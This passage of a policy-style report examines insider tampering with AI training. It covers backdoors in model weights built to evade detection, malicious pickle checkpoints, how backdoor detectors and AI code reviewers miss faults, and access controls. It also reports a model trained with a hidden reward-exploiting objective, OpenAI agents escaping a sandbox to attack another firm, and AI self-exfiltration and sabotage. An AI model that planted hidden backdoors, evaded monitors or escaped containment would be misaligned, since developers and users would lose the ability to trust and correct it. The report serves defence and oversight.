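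Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, developed a more systematic method for image classifiers. They designed a faint change to the input image as the trigger, then adjusted a small part of the weights in the last layers so that the trigger produced the answer they wanted. Random noise on the adjusted weights hid the pattern. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked 93.5% to 99.6% of the time in three kinds of network, and accuracy on images without the trigger fell by 1.5 to about 8 percentage points.

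They also proved that, under a standard assumption about a statistical problem called sparse PCA, no efficient program can tell an edited model from a clean one, even with all the weights. The proof concerns a user who downloads a model from a stranger and has nothing to compare it with, so the clean model in the proof is a copy of the original with random noise added.

A developer can detect the edit much more easily. If it still has the original file, or just a hash recorded when the run saved it, it can immediately see that the weights changed. It also usually knows how accurate the model was before the edit, so it would easily notice an 8-point drop and might question even a 1.5-point one.

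### Checkpoint files that run code

Opening a checkpoint can also compromise the machine. PyTorch has long saved checkpoints with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and these instructions can call other functions. A malicious file can therefore run code with the permissions of the account that opens it, which on a training cluster often has access to shared storage. The ByteDance colleagues allege that a checkpoint of this kind gave Tian renewed access to machines. Reese and colleagues cite a 2024 report of 100 models on Hugging Face that ran malicious code.

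Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, removes the risk of code running when a checkpoint is loaded, because it stores only arrays of numbers and their names, types and sizes. PyTorch instead added a restricted loader that accepts a limited set of object types, and made it the default in version 2.6, in January 2025. That April, PyTorch's maintainers warned that a crafted file could still run code through the restricted loader in versions before 2.6, so teams that rely on it need an up-to-date copy.

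Training checkpoints are harder to convert to a safe format such as safetensors than finished models are, because they often hold settings and other Python objects as well as arrays. A safe format protects only the machine that loads the file, since an insider can save altered weights in safetensors as easily as in any other format.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that when a client pays an untrusted company to train a model, in some cases no efficient test of the finished model can find a backdoor. A test is "efficient" if its running time does not explode as the model grows.

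One of their constructions uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature for a message, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. The attacker adds a component to the model that reads part of each input as a message and part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the model's answer. Otherwise, the model behaves exactly as before. Testers who only send inputs and read the answers would have to forge a signature to find a difference.

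If one value in 2¹²⁸ is a valid signature, a tester who tried a billion random inputs a second for a year would have about a 1 in 10²² chance of finding it. The proof assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

A tester who reads the weights might still notice the signature checker, which the researchers did not try to hide. Running the checker can also take a lot of computation, as *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) reported when it applied the method to image classification.

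The other main construction stays hidden even from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to Random Fourier Features, a method for training a network with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random numbers that training never adjusts. The attacker runs the correct program on the correct data but draws these numbers from a doctored source containing a secret pattern. Adding that pattern to any input then reverses the model's answer. Telling the doctored numbers from properly drawn ones is as hard as Continuous Learning With Errors, which is related to the problems behind encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The researchers proved a similar result for another simple kind of one-layer network, under a different assumption.

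In that case, even proof that the right program ran on the right data would not protect the client unless it also covered the random numbers.

### What the theorem does not cover

Large language models have many layers, and training adjusts nearly all their weights. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the random-number construction as a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive ordinary training. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) still uses the same simple networks.

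The signature backdoor can survive further training. The researchers proved that an attacker can rewrite any network so that gradient descent, the usual training method, never changes its weights. A customer then couldn't remove the backdoor with a little extra training. The technique would be much less useful to an insider partway through a run, since engineers would soon notice that the weights had stopped changing.

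Another weakness of the random-number backdoor is that the attacker triggers it by adding the same secret to each input they alter. Anyone who obtained one altered input and its original could subtract one from the other to recover the secret, then set off the backdoor at will. Records of the model's use might reveal the secret, although inspecting the model itself would not.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. Many models have natural weak points where a small change to the input alters the answer. In the 2022 random-number construction, someone without the secret could produce stronger changes than the attacker, so the attacker would gain no advantage from planting the backdoor.

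Their own construction gives the attacker a large advantage and works in some deep networks. The attacker can change any input substantially while the model's output stays almost the same, which could help to get something past a filter. The backdoor is hard to detect even with unlimited computing power. If the first layer compresses 100 input numbers into one and half the models have the backdoor, such a tester would be right only about 55% of the time, ignoring slowly growing factors. However, the first layer must be random and stay fixed during training, and the later layers must roughly preserve distances. Ordinary language models don't meet these conditions.

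Researchers have also designed cryptographic backdoors for language models, with different compromises. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 method that relies on a technique for scrambling programs. The technique is still far too slow for practical use, and the method requires even the honest models to contain scrambled circuits. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) discusses building cryptographic functions into a language model's weights. Nobody can trigger the backdoor without the key, even with full access to the model, but the backdoor is not fully hidden from someone who reads the weights.

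These results rule out a general test that could clear every possible model, but they don't show that an insider at an AI company could plant an undetectable backdoor in a current language model.

### How well backdoor searches have worked

IARPA's TrojAI programme, which began in 2019, provides the longest record of attempts to find backdoors in practice. Research teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on models the teams had not seen. Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches. Weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in the weights, is fast but becomes much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion, which reconstructs the trigger from the model's answers, did better as the models grew but takes far more computing.

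The programme scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In a 2024 round on language models, four teams' detectors scored 1.

The organisers had included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. They later ran the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and the worst result fell to roughly chance. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, and an earlier test was more encouraging. Its question-answering models had weaker backdoors, but the typical detector's score fell by less than 0.05. Still, a perfect score on reliable backdoors is poor evidence that a detector will catch unreliable ones. An attacker might find an unreliable backdoor good enough, since a trigger that works one time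 in ten has an 88% chance of working at least once in 20 attempts.

The contest also gave the detectors help that a developer would lack. Teams trained many of them on large collections of clean and backdoored models, and one image detector gained about 10 points of accuracy for every tenfold increase in the number of examples. A leading AI company has only a few full-scale models of its own. Detectors often adapted too closely to one round of the contest and did worse on other data. The programme did not evaluate models above about seven billion weights, and Reese and colleagues consider the older methods obsolete for today's largest language models.

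Choudhary and colleagues tested their edited image classifiers against three published detectors, including FeatureRE, which came from a TrojAI team. The detectors' average advantage was 0.12, where 0 is no better than guessing. A detector that flagged 56% of backdoored models and 44% of clean ones would have roughly that advantage. If a developer thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone had planted a backdoor in its model, an alarm from such a detector would raise that chance only to about 1.3 in 1,000.

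Human investigators have done better in some settings. In March 2025 Anthropic researchers reported training a language model with the hidden objective of exploiting known errors in reward models. Four teams who knew nothing about the objective looked for problems in the model. Three found the objective, using the model's weights, behaviour and training data. The team that failed could only send the model prompts and read its answers.

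The exercise shows that access to a model's internals and training data can make a large difference. But the objective influenced the model's behaviour in many situations, so it was easier to find than a backdoor with a secret trigger. The training data also contained clues, which an insider who changed the loss code would not leave there.

### Why the training process needs its own checks

Investigators searching a finished model for a backdoor have to guess what to look for. When they check the training process, they can compare it with a known reference, for example by comparing the code that ran with the code the team approved, or a checkpoint with its recorded hash. This works equally well whether an edit is crude or mathematically proven to be concealed.

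The data-order attacks, the 2022 random-number construction and Bogdanov and colleagues' deep networks all replace something that should have been random. They can leave the training examples untouched, and the finished model may show no sign of the change. Developers therefore need to record a run's code, its data and the source of its random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers. Inside a company, someone outside the project could choose the seed, the starting value from which a program generates them. The team would also have to check the library that uses the seed, since an altered version could produce a doctored order from a properly chosen seed.

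Process checks would miss a harmful change that reviewers had approved, as they probably would have missed the reward errors at Anthropic and OpenAI. Tests of the finished model can catch such a change when its effects are visible. They are good at finding lost ability, behaviour that appears all the time, and backdoors that are crude or easy to trigger. Banerjee and Aarne add monitoring after release because they assume a developer may never be certain that a model is clean. Monitoring would give the developer a chance to catch a backdoor when someone uses it.

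Product tests are more useful if developers run them on every saved checkpoint, not only the last. If accuracy drops or a strange behaviour appears between two checkpoints, investigators know which few hours or days of the run to examine. They can then compare the code, data order and access records from that period.

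## Would code review catch the change?

In code review, a second engineer reads a proposed change before it enters the shared codebase. This stops tampering only if every change that can affect training goes through a reviewer and the reviewer notices the harm. A company can use software to require approval for each change, but it can't ensure that the reviewer spots the problem. In experiments, reviewers missed many faults even when they knew to look for them.

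### Changes that no reviewer sees

A review of the project's code would have missed much of the tampering that the former ByteDance colleagues allege, including the edit to PyTorch inside a container. But the change they blame for LlamaGen's failures was in the repository's history, according to 虎嗅网, and a reviewer could have read it in March 2024. It is unclear whether changes to that code needed anyone's approval.

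Even changes to a repository often go in without review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests, or proposed changes, in open-source AI research projects. About 80% of those without signs of AI use had a formal review by someone other than the author. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use. That gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests a few prolific people accounted for it. Review rates at private companies may be higher or lower.

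A review rule offers little protection if staff can bypass it, as xAI found when someone got around its review of changes to Grok's prompt. SLSA, an industry specification for protecting software between its source code and its users, cites a similar case at SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency project. A contractor with repository access added a change that redirected cryptocurrency to the contractor. Two-person review could have caught it, but only if the repository blocked unreviewed changes from everyone with access.

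### Running only reviewed and signed code

The remedy is for the cluster to refuse any program that lacks a record of review. Google has built this into Borg, the system that runs its services. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes the process:

1. An engineer proposes a change. At least one other engineer has to approve it, and so do the owners of the system it affects.
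2. An isolated build system turns the approved source code into a program. It signs a provenance record that lists the sources, the other software the program depends on, the build settings and the program's hash.
3. The build system packages the program in a container image.
4. When someone submits a job, Borg checks the record against a policy for that service. A job that fails does not start, even if the person who submitted it has the right to launch jobs.
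5. At least once a day, another process checks that running jobs still comply.

Configuration files and command-line settings go through the same review. This would matter for training, where someone could change the learning rate or the weight of a reward term without editing any code. Engineers can override the launch check in an emergency, but they must give a reason, and the system keeps a reference to the code and alerts the security team. In November 2025, Lees and Chuvakin (2025) still presented the approach as Google's way of verifying its code.

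Google's system mainly protects user data, but its key ideas went into SLSA, which any company can use. SLSA's Build track has four levels. Level 0 requires nothing. Level 1 requires a provenance record, which helps to find mistakes. At level 2, a hosted build service signs the record, which makes tampering after the build detectable. For example, if someone altered a library in a finished image, the image would no longer match its signed record. Level 3 also hardens the build service against tampering during the build.

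Someone still has to check the build record. Many companies manage their containers with Kubernetes, which by default runs any image it can fetch. *Kube Policies BinauthZ*, by engineers at the payments company Block, notes that this includes an image someone swapped after the build. Block therefore added a check of signatures and build records before a container can start.

If the colleagues are right, a check at launch would not have been enough at ByteDance, because someone who can log in to a running container can edit its files after launch. Training jobs also often load research code from shared folders outside the image. Developers should make installed libraries read-only, record the hash of every code file a job loads, and refuse training code from unapproved locations. LlamaGen's T5 weights were data, not code, so they would have needed their own hash. None of these checks would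 have prevented the job stoppages that Tian admits.

### Protecting a reward function

A developer who wants to protect the code that scores a model's answers to maths problems should also protect the settings that weight each reward term, the code that chooses a checker for each answer, and the instructions for any language model that grades answers. Otherwise a reviewer could approve every line of the scoring function while someone changed the score elsewhere.

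A few named people should own these files. An owner's changes should need approval from another owner, and any later edit should cancel that approval. The team should also pin outside libraries by recording the exact version and hash of each. A new release of the library that parses equations, for example, could then enter training only after an owner approved it.

Next, the team needs tests with known scores. It could store 300 answers, agree on the correct score for each, and block any version of the function that gives a different result. The test should compare each reward term as well as the total. A reversed sign would fail immediately. But if someone added 0.01 for answers with a particular feature, the test would fail only if a stored answer had that feature. If 1% of answers have it, the chance that at least one of the 300 does is

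1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

If 0.1% have it, the chance is only about 26%.

Running the old and new versions on 10,000 recent rollouts would be a stronger test. A feature found in 0.1% of answers would appear in about ten of the 10,000, and the reviewer would see every answer whose score had changed. This is quick for a rule-based checker, but a language model grader would have to score each answer several times.

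General tests of a model before training are no substitute. *torchtest2* (2026), which presents a tool for such tests, examined 27 real faults, drawn from two collections, that had spoiled training without causing an error message. No test of the model alone could have caught 21 of them, because they were in the surrounding code, such as the training loop, the data loader or the communication between chips.

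### How often human reviewers notice a fault

Reviewers find far more faults when they know what kind to look for. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, mostly software engineers, to review a change to a Java program. The researchers had planted two security flaws: an error message that revealed sensitive information and a password protected with MD5, a method long known to be weak. Of the 33 reviewers without special instructions, one (3%) found the error message flaw and seven (21%) found the password flaw. Among the 117 reviewers told to look for security problems, the rates were 46% and 62%. Some of them also received a checklist, which made no measurable difference even when the researchers tailored it to the two flaws.

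Some uninstructed reviewers said they had focused on other things, such as readability. One assumed that someone else would do a separate security assessment. A reviewer of reward code could similarly assume that the evaluation team would catch any bad effect on the model.

These rates suggest that clear instructions help more than a second reviewer. If two uninstructed reviewers worked independently, at least one would find the flaw about 6% of the time for the error message and 38% for the password. With two instructed reviewers, those figures would be 71% and 86%. The actual benefit of a second reviewer is probably smaller, because people tend to miss the same things.

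Instructions do not help everyone. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which 146 people were given a change of about 140 lines with one planted vulnerability. For some, it was a textbook weakness that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. For the others, it was a failure to reject negative numbers, which was much harder to spot. Even after a warning that the change contained a vulnerability, 60 of the 146 (41%) never found it.

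Altered reward code is probably more like the missing check on negative numbers, since it has no well-known pattern to recognise. But both experiments used online volunteers reviewing unfamiliar code, while a reward function's owners should know how it is supposed to work. Neither experiment used machine learning code, so the rates are only a rough guide.

### How often AI reviewers notice a fault

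AI reviewers have improved quickly, but their results depend heavily on what they have to find. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on changes that had introduced real bugs. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) used issues that human reviewers had raised. *PROBE* (2026) had models search whole codebases for bugs that the maintainers later fixed. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) had a model read each program eight times and counted the program as flagged if any reading raised a serious problem.

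| Study | Known faults | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, best model | 1,000 bugs in open-source projects | 71.9% |
| Kumar, eight models | Issues raised in 350 pull requests | 15–31% |
| *PROBE*, ten models | Bugs fixed by maintainers | At most 20.8% |
| Dong, general code | 110 faulty programs | 30.0%, with alarms on 16.0% of 150 correct ones |
| Dong, scientific code | 81 faulty programs | 72.8%, with alarms on 36.0% of 150 correct ones |

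Yang and colleagues provide the best evidence on current models. The best model available in February 2026 found 47.7% of the bugs, and by July a newer one found 71.9%. Adding the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the changes went in raised the total to 82.1%. But the models did up to 25.5% worse on a large company's private code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the rest of the project. They also struggled with large changes, and some trusted misleading descriptions or comments. That trust is a serious weakness if an insider wrote the change, because the author of a change usually writes its description.

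Models may be better at finding crude changes to a reward function than subtle ones. In *PROBE*, the bugs they found were disproportionately local mistakes, such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons. A reversed sign is this kind of mistake, but a small bonus for a certain style of answer may be correct arithmetic, and a reviewer would have to know what the function should reward to object to it.

Dong's results support this distinction. The first three groups of AI reviewers missed 57 of the 110 faulty general programs in every reading. Two AI raters later judged that, for 44 of those 57, the written task had not settled what the program should do. A team should therefore write down what each reward term is for, so that a reviewer can check the code against that description.

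Of the programs in these studies, the scientific ones are the most like training code. Suppose one in 1,000 changes to reward code is harmful, and an AI reviewer performs as it did on those programs. It would have about a 73% chance of flagging the harmful change, but would also flag about 360 honest ones. Engineers would soon stop taking its alarms seriously. The true rate of false alarms could be lower, because some of the benchmark's apparent false alarms may have been real faults that its tests missed. Even so, AI reviewers are more useful for choosing which changes an owner should examine closely than for accusing anyone.

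### XZ Utils and the trusted maintainer

A reviewer may also be less critical of a colleague with a long record of good work. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft software engineer, noticed that logins to a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many Linux systems, and found a backdoor in its two latest versions. The backdoor could have let an attacker with the right key run commands on affected servers.

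The person responsible, who used the name Jia Tan, had contributed useful work for about two years and had become a co-maintainer who could publish releases. Part of the malicious code was in the repository, disguised as test data. The script that activated it was only in the packaged release that Linux distributors downloaded, so anyone who reviewed the repository alone would have missed it.

A signed record from an independent build service could have shown that the release did not match the repository. The record would not have helped if Jia Tan had also put the script in the repository. Catching it would then have required a second maintainer to question a trusted colleague's work, and volunteer projects like XZ Utils have few people to do that. At an AI company, requiring a second owner's approval would at least mean that one person's reputation was not enough to get a change accepted.

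AI developers also rely on outside packages that they have not reviewed. Google acknowledges it often lacks the same review controls for every change that outside developers make to the code it imports. A package's SLSA level does not cover the packages it depends on, so a developer has to check those separately.

### More code for each reviewer

Google and Anthropic both say that AI now writes most of their new code, so their engineers have more to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) measured the effect at a mid-sized software company that had told its staff to double their output with AI. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

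The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of all pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without one stayed at about half. Reviewers may have read the code carefully before approving it without comment, but the approval doesn't show whether they did.

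The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed about the same, and the researchers found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. This is somewhat reassuring about accidental bugs but much less so about tampering, because engineers undo a change when they notice it causing trouble, and a subtle change to a reward function might never cause visible trouble. The company was also unusually enthusiastic about AI, so other companies may see smaller effects.

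*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests that people had written with AI closed without explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. Requiring an owner's approval for changes to reward code would close this gap for the files that matter most.

The AI that writes the code could also tamper with it. Delaney and colleagues list corruption of training code by staff or an AI model among the risks that developers should report. Dong's system requires the AI reviewer to come from a different company than the AI that wrote the code. On scientific code, the model that wrote the programs had a fault detection rate 46.9 percentage points lower than the outside reviewer's. However, it also raised fewer false alarms, and the two models ran with different settings,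 so the result does not show that a model reviews its own work more leniently.

### The cost to research

The strongest practical objection to strict review is that it slows research. A researcher may try many versions of a reward function in a day, most of which will never be used again. If an owner had to approve each one, the researcher would waste time waiting, and owners would probably start approving versions without reading them. Google lists iterative development of machine learning code among the few kinds of work that do not suit human review before the code runs, and relies on other controls for it.

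Developers can start by requiring review for a small set of files that many runs share, such as the standard container image, the optimizer, the code that saves checkpoints, and the reward functions for models they intend to release. Experiments could use unreviewed reward code as long as the system recorded the exact version and nobody could build a released model on the resulting weights. Google has a similar, lighter policy for some services, which requires only that it can trace the code to its source.

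This would leave exploratory projects like LlamaGen less protected. But an experiment can still start from a signed image even if nobody reads the researcher's own code.

A short list of protected files also makes better review practical. For each change, an owner could be required to explain why every altered score should be different. That requirement is closer to the specific instruction that helped reviewers in the 2022 experiment than a general request to approve a large pull request is.

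## Which access controls would prevent it?

Access controls determine which accounts may change which files and stop which jobs, so unlike code review, they can stop someone who edits a file directly on a training machine or in shared storage. The table applies seven common controls to the interference at ByteDance and to Wang's deletion of another department's files in Beijing. It assumes that Tian used the cluster access he had been given. His exact permissions are not public, and according to one account from 2024, he exploited a software weakness, which these controls might not have stopped.

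| Control | ByteDance | Beijing deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege on machines and shared storage | Blocks changes to Goku and LlamaGen, which were not Tian's projects (alleged) | Blocks it |
| No administrator rights on other people's machines | Blocks the altered PyTorch library (alleged) | Blocks it |
| A separate account for each job | Blocks stopping another intern's jobs (admitted) | Little effect, because Wang used his own login |
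| Read-only shared weights | Blocks the altered T5 weights (alleged) | Little effect, because the files were still in use |
| Two-person approval for shared files and large deletions | Blocks changes to shared weights (alleged), but not stopped jobs (admitted) | Blocks it |
| Records that users cannot edit | Record logins and changed files | Record the deletion, and could trigger an alarm |
| Prompt withdrawal of old access | No effect before discovery, because Tian still worked there | Blocks it |

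### Who can change a project's files

Tian worked on a separate image generation project, so he had no obvious need to change files on Goku's machines or in LlamaGen's folders. 虎嗅网 says his login to the Goku machine exceeded his authority. If so, ByteDance had a suitable rule, but the machine still accepted his login. Wang's department likewise told its staff they would lose access to the old cluster, but left his login working.

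Least privilege is much weaker against someone who tampers with their own project. A researcher who maintains a reward function has to be able to change it, so the developer has to rely on review and records instead.

Colleagues mostly need to read each other's files, not change them, so restricting changes barely slows ordinary work. It can cause longer delays when something breaks. If an engineer had needed to wait 15 minutes for permission every time the Goku training run crashed, the chips would have stood idle for about a tenth of the time in the worst weeks, when the run reportedly lasted two or three hours between crashes. The team could avoid this by giving the engineer on duty write access that expires automatically at the end of the shift.

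### Administrator rights and job accounts

An administrator of a machine can usually change any file on it, including files inside other people's containers. According to the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, the colleagues allege that installation scripts used administrator rights to replace PyTorch files. Without those rights, the replacement would probably have failed, because ordinary users normally cannot write to installed system libraries. 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) reports that Wang also ran his deletion with the highest administrator rights, on a cluster his department had already left.

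Tian's account also supports limiting these rights. If the intern whose jobs he stopped was an administrator, as he says, the same limit would have prevented the dispute that provoked him.

Researchers want administrator rights mainly to install software. A company can grant a researcher these rights inside their own container, but not on the host machine or in other people's containers. Some changes, such as installing a new chip driver, would then have to wait for infrastructure staff.

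Each training job can run under its own account, which can read the job's code and data but write only to the job's output folder. Only the job's owner and the engineer on duty can stop it. These controls would have blocked the acts Tian admits, unless he was an administrator. They would also limit the harm from malicious checkpoints like those the colleagues allege, since the hidden code would have only that job's permissions.

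Software can create these accounts automatically, so they add little daily work. But colleagues could no longer stop an abandoned job that was holding chips they needed. The scheduler should therefore openly cap each person's share and reclaim the excess, which is what Tian says he was trying to do.

### Shared weights and checkpoints

According to 虎嗅网, LlamaGen's author ended his trouble with a fresh copy of T5 and locked the permissions on it. A company could lock its copy of every published model in the same way. This would hardly inconvenience researchers, because published weights never need to change.

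虎嗅网 also reports that the project kept its text features, the numbers T5 calculated from the captions, in a shared folder. Files like these need the same protection as the weights, because altered features would spoil training even if the weights were intact.

A run's own checkpoints are harder to protect because the job has to keep adding new ones, but it never needs to change the old ones. Banerjee and Aarne recommend write-once storage for training data, which accepts new files but does not let anyone alter or delete existing ones. The same storage would suit checkpoints, and the main drawback is the space required. At 12 bytes per weight, including the optimizer state, one checkpoint of Reflection's model with 501.3 billion weights would take about 6 terabytes. Keeping one every hour for four weeks would take about 4,000 terabytes, while keeping one a day would take about 170. A team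 could therefore save a checkpoint every hour for crash recovery and copy one a day to write-once storage.

### Two-person approval

Two-person approval requires a second person to agree before an action takes effect. Requiring it for every file change would halt research, so it fits rare actions with large consequences. Banerjee and Aarne recommend it for changing datasets and data filters and for deploying a model. The two Chinese cases suggest it should also cover changing shared weights, granting temporary administrator rights and deleting another department's files.

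Requiring a second person's approval would probably have stopped Wang, because he would have had to explain to a colleague why he was deleting the games department's folder. It is less certain to stop someone with a plausible story. Tian's team accepted for a day his explanation that he wanted to study the code, and a busy approver might have done the same.

Approval rules also have to apply to executives, who can present unusual access as a business need, as Banerjee and Aarne point out. A company can reduce this risk by requiring two people for any override of the controls as well, and by reporting each override to someone outside the executive's chain of command.

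### Login and change records

Logs don't prevent tampering, but at ByteDance they narrowed the search to two people. This works only if each person has their own login and the suspect can't edit the logs. Administrators can often change the logs on a machine, so each machine should immediately send a copy to a system that the cluster's administrators can't alter.

File dates are weak evidence for the same reason. According to 钛媒体, the colleagues allege that the scripts restored the dates and ownership details of the files they replaced. A hash of the original file, stored elsewhere, would still have exposed the change.

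The Goku team read the login records only after it found the altered library, months after the alleged interference began. 凤凰网 argues that a team that can't promptly check its code changes, access logs and experiment versions doesn't know whether its results are reliable. Software could have compared the logins with the list of project members every day and raised an alarm when an installed library changed during a job. Such changes are rare in normal work, so there should be few false alarms.

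Wang's deletion is an even clearer case for alarms. It removed 89 terabytes in about 17 hours. If the speed was steady, an alarm that led someone to stop it after one hour would have saved about 94% of the data. Storage that keeps deleted files for a few weeks would have saved all the data, as long as Wang did not have permission to erase those files permanently.

Keeping records takes researchers little time but reduces their privacy, since the records show when each person works and what they open. Recording only logins, changes and deletions on shared systems would be less intrusive than recording everything people type. The company bears the larger burden because it needs staff to respond to the alarms.

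### Closing old accounts

The simplest control, closing an account when its owner no longer needs it, would have been enough in Wang's case. The department wanted people to move their files first, but it could have made the old cluster read-only during the move and closed the accounts afterwards. A company can easily test this control by trying to log in to each retired system with accounts that should no longer work.

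At ByteDance, withdrawing access could matter only after someone suspected Tian. DoNews reports that he told the podcast *elsewhere* he lost access, including to the company's chat system, soon after he was discovered. It is unclear from the reports whether this happened on 30 July, when the team learned of his login, or on 31 July, when it found the scripts. Temporarily suspending access on 30 July would have protected the evidence, and the company could have done this for everyone who had used the machine, without accusing anyone.

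Closing an account does not remove programs that its owner has installed. The colleagues allege that some of Tian's code would start again with new jobs, and Davis Lu's kill switch took effect when his employer disabled his account. A company that dismisses a suspect should also rebuild the affected machines from a trusted image, after saving a copy for investigators.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they do

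Published descriptions of security at AI companies focus on protecting model weights. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it uses for models that could help people make dangerous weapons. It listed two-person authorisation for access to weights, a rule that only approved programs may run on staff computers, limits on how fast data can leave its systems, and stricter procedures for changing those systems.

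Delaney and colleagues quote Anthropic's February 2026 risk report as saying that "sophisticated insiders" remain out of scope for ASL-3, because defending against them would need more security investment than Anthropic has achieved. They give insiders who work with a foreign intelligence service as an example. An intern with a grievance would not normally count as sophisticated, so this exception doesn't excuse a company for failing to prevent acts like those reported at ByteDance.

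In *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (June 2024), OpenAI says that staff need approval from several people to access sensitive resources in its research systems, such as storage that holds model weights, and that this access expires after a set time. Its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, which Delaney and colleagues quote, requires safeguards to be robust to "malicious actors (either internal or external)" and to misaligned models, which pursue goals their developer did not intend.

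After its AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI announced stricter controls on its infrastructure and accepted that the controls would temporarily slow its research, according to CzechCrunch's *Nový model od OpenAI utekl z virtuálního vězení a napadl jinou firmu*. The article gives no figure for the slowdown.

The companies' own accounts show which controls exist in some form, but not whether a researcher could still alter a colleague's container or a shared reward function. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers test this by having security specialists act as insiders. They also propose counting the people who can query a model, retrain it or reach its weights. Those counts could miss someone who can edit the reward code but not the weights, so developers should also count the people with write access to training code and shared libraries.

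### Guarding against theft and against modification

The best-known independent standard is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the research organisation RAND. It defines five security levels by the attackers a company could probably resist. Level 1 covers amateurs, and level 2 covers professional criminals who look for easy targets. Level 3 adds criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 covers ordinary operations by the most capable states, and level 5 covers their top-priority operations. RAND's main advice includes storing weights in a few tightly controlled places and letting fewer people access them.

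Much of this also helps against tampering, because someone who can't log in can't copy or alter the weights. But RAND wrote its security levels for theft, and Banerjee and Aarne say that no equivalent framework exists for integrity, the assurance that nobody has secretly changed a model, its data or the systems that produce it. They want the US standards agency NIST to write voluntary guidance, and they want government red teams to test the companies' defences by attacking them.

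Someone stealing a model has to read the weights and copy them off the company's network. If the model takes up 1 terabyte and the network allows 10 megabytes a second out, copying it takes about 28 hours, which gives the company time to notice. Someone tampering with a reward function may change only a few dozen characters, which never leave the cluster, so neither limits on outgoing data nor encryption of the weights would prevent it. Protecting a model from tampering therefore requires a second access list, of people who can write to anything that affects training. This list will often be longer than the list of people who can copy the weights.

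A finished model should never change, so Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly comparing the copy in use with a recorded hash. This check doesn't work during training because the weights change at every step, and Banerjee and Aarne call for more research on this problem.

A company can't take back stolen weights, but it can recover from modified ones by returning to a clean checkpoint, if it kept one that the insider could not reach. RAND's advice to keep few copies of the weights is compatible with keeping such a checkpoint, provided one of those copies is on write-once storage.

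Secrecy can also make tampering harder to notice. Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing knowledge of the data filters between teams so that no insider understands the whole system. They concede that this slows work, may make the filters worse and concentrates power in the few people who know everything. Dividing knowledge of reward code in the same way would also leave fewer people able to recognise a wrong change.

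### Legal duties in force

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, comes closest to requiring protection against insider tampering. It makes large developers of frontier models publish a framework describing, among other things, their cybersecurity practices to "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This covers an employee who alters a checkpoint. The clause does not mention training code, so it is less clear whether it covers an employee who changes the reward function and thereby alters the weights through training.

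Delaney and colleagues point out that the law sets no minimum standard. A developer has to describe its practices and follow that description, even if the practices are weak. Developers must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But unauthorised modification of weights counts as a serious incident only if it causes death or injury, so a company could discover a sabotaged run, restore a checkpoint and not have to report it to the state.

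SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Suppose that Goku had used 500 GPUs at 10¹⁵ calculations a second, without a break, for two months. The total would be

500 × 10¹⁵ × 5.2 million seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴,

or about a fortieth of the threshold. Even if ByteDance had been a Californian company in 2026, a project of that size would have been exempt. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, has largely the same text.

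The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and its code of practice sets out one way to comply. Under Appendix 4.4, companies that sign the code must defend themselves from "insider threats, including in the form of (self-)exfiltration or sabotage" by AI models. Self-exfiltration means that a model copies its own weights out of the developer's control. Signatories must also describe to the EU's AI Office all the security measures they have put in place, so the regulator can at least ask who has write access to training systems. Developers that have not signed must show in another way that they comply with the Act.

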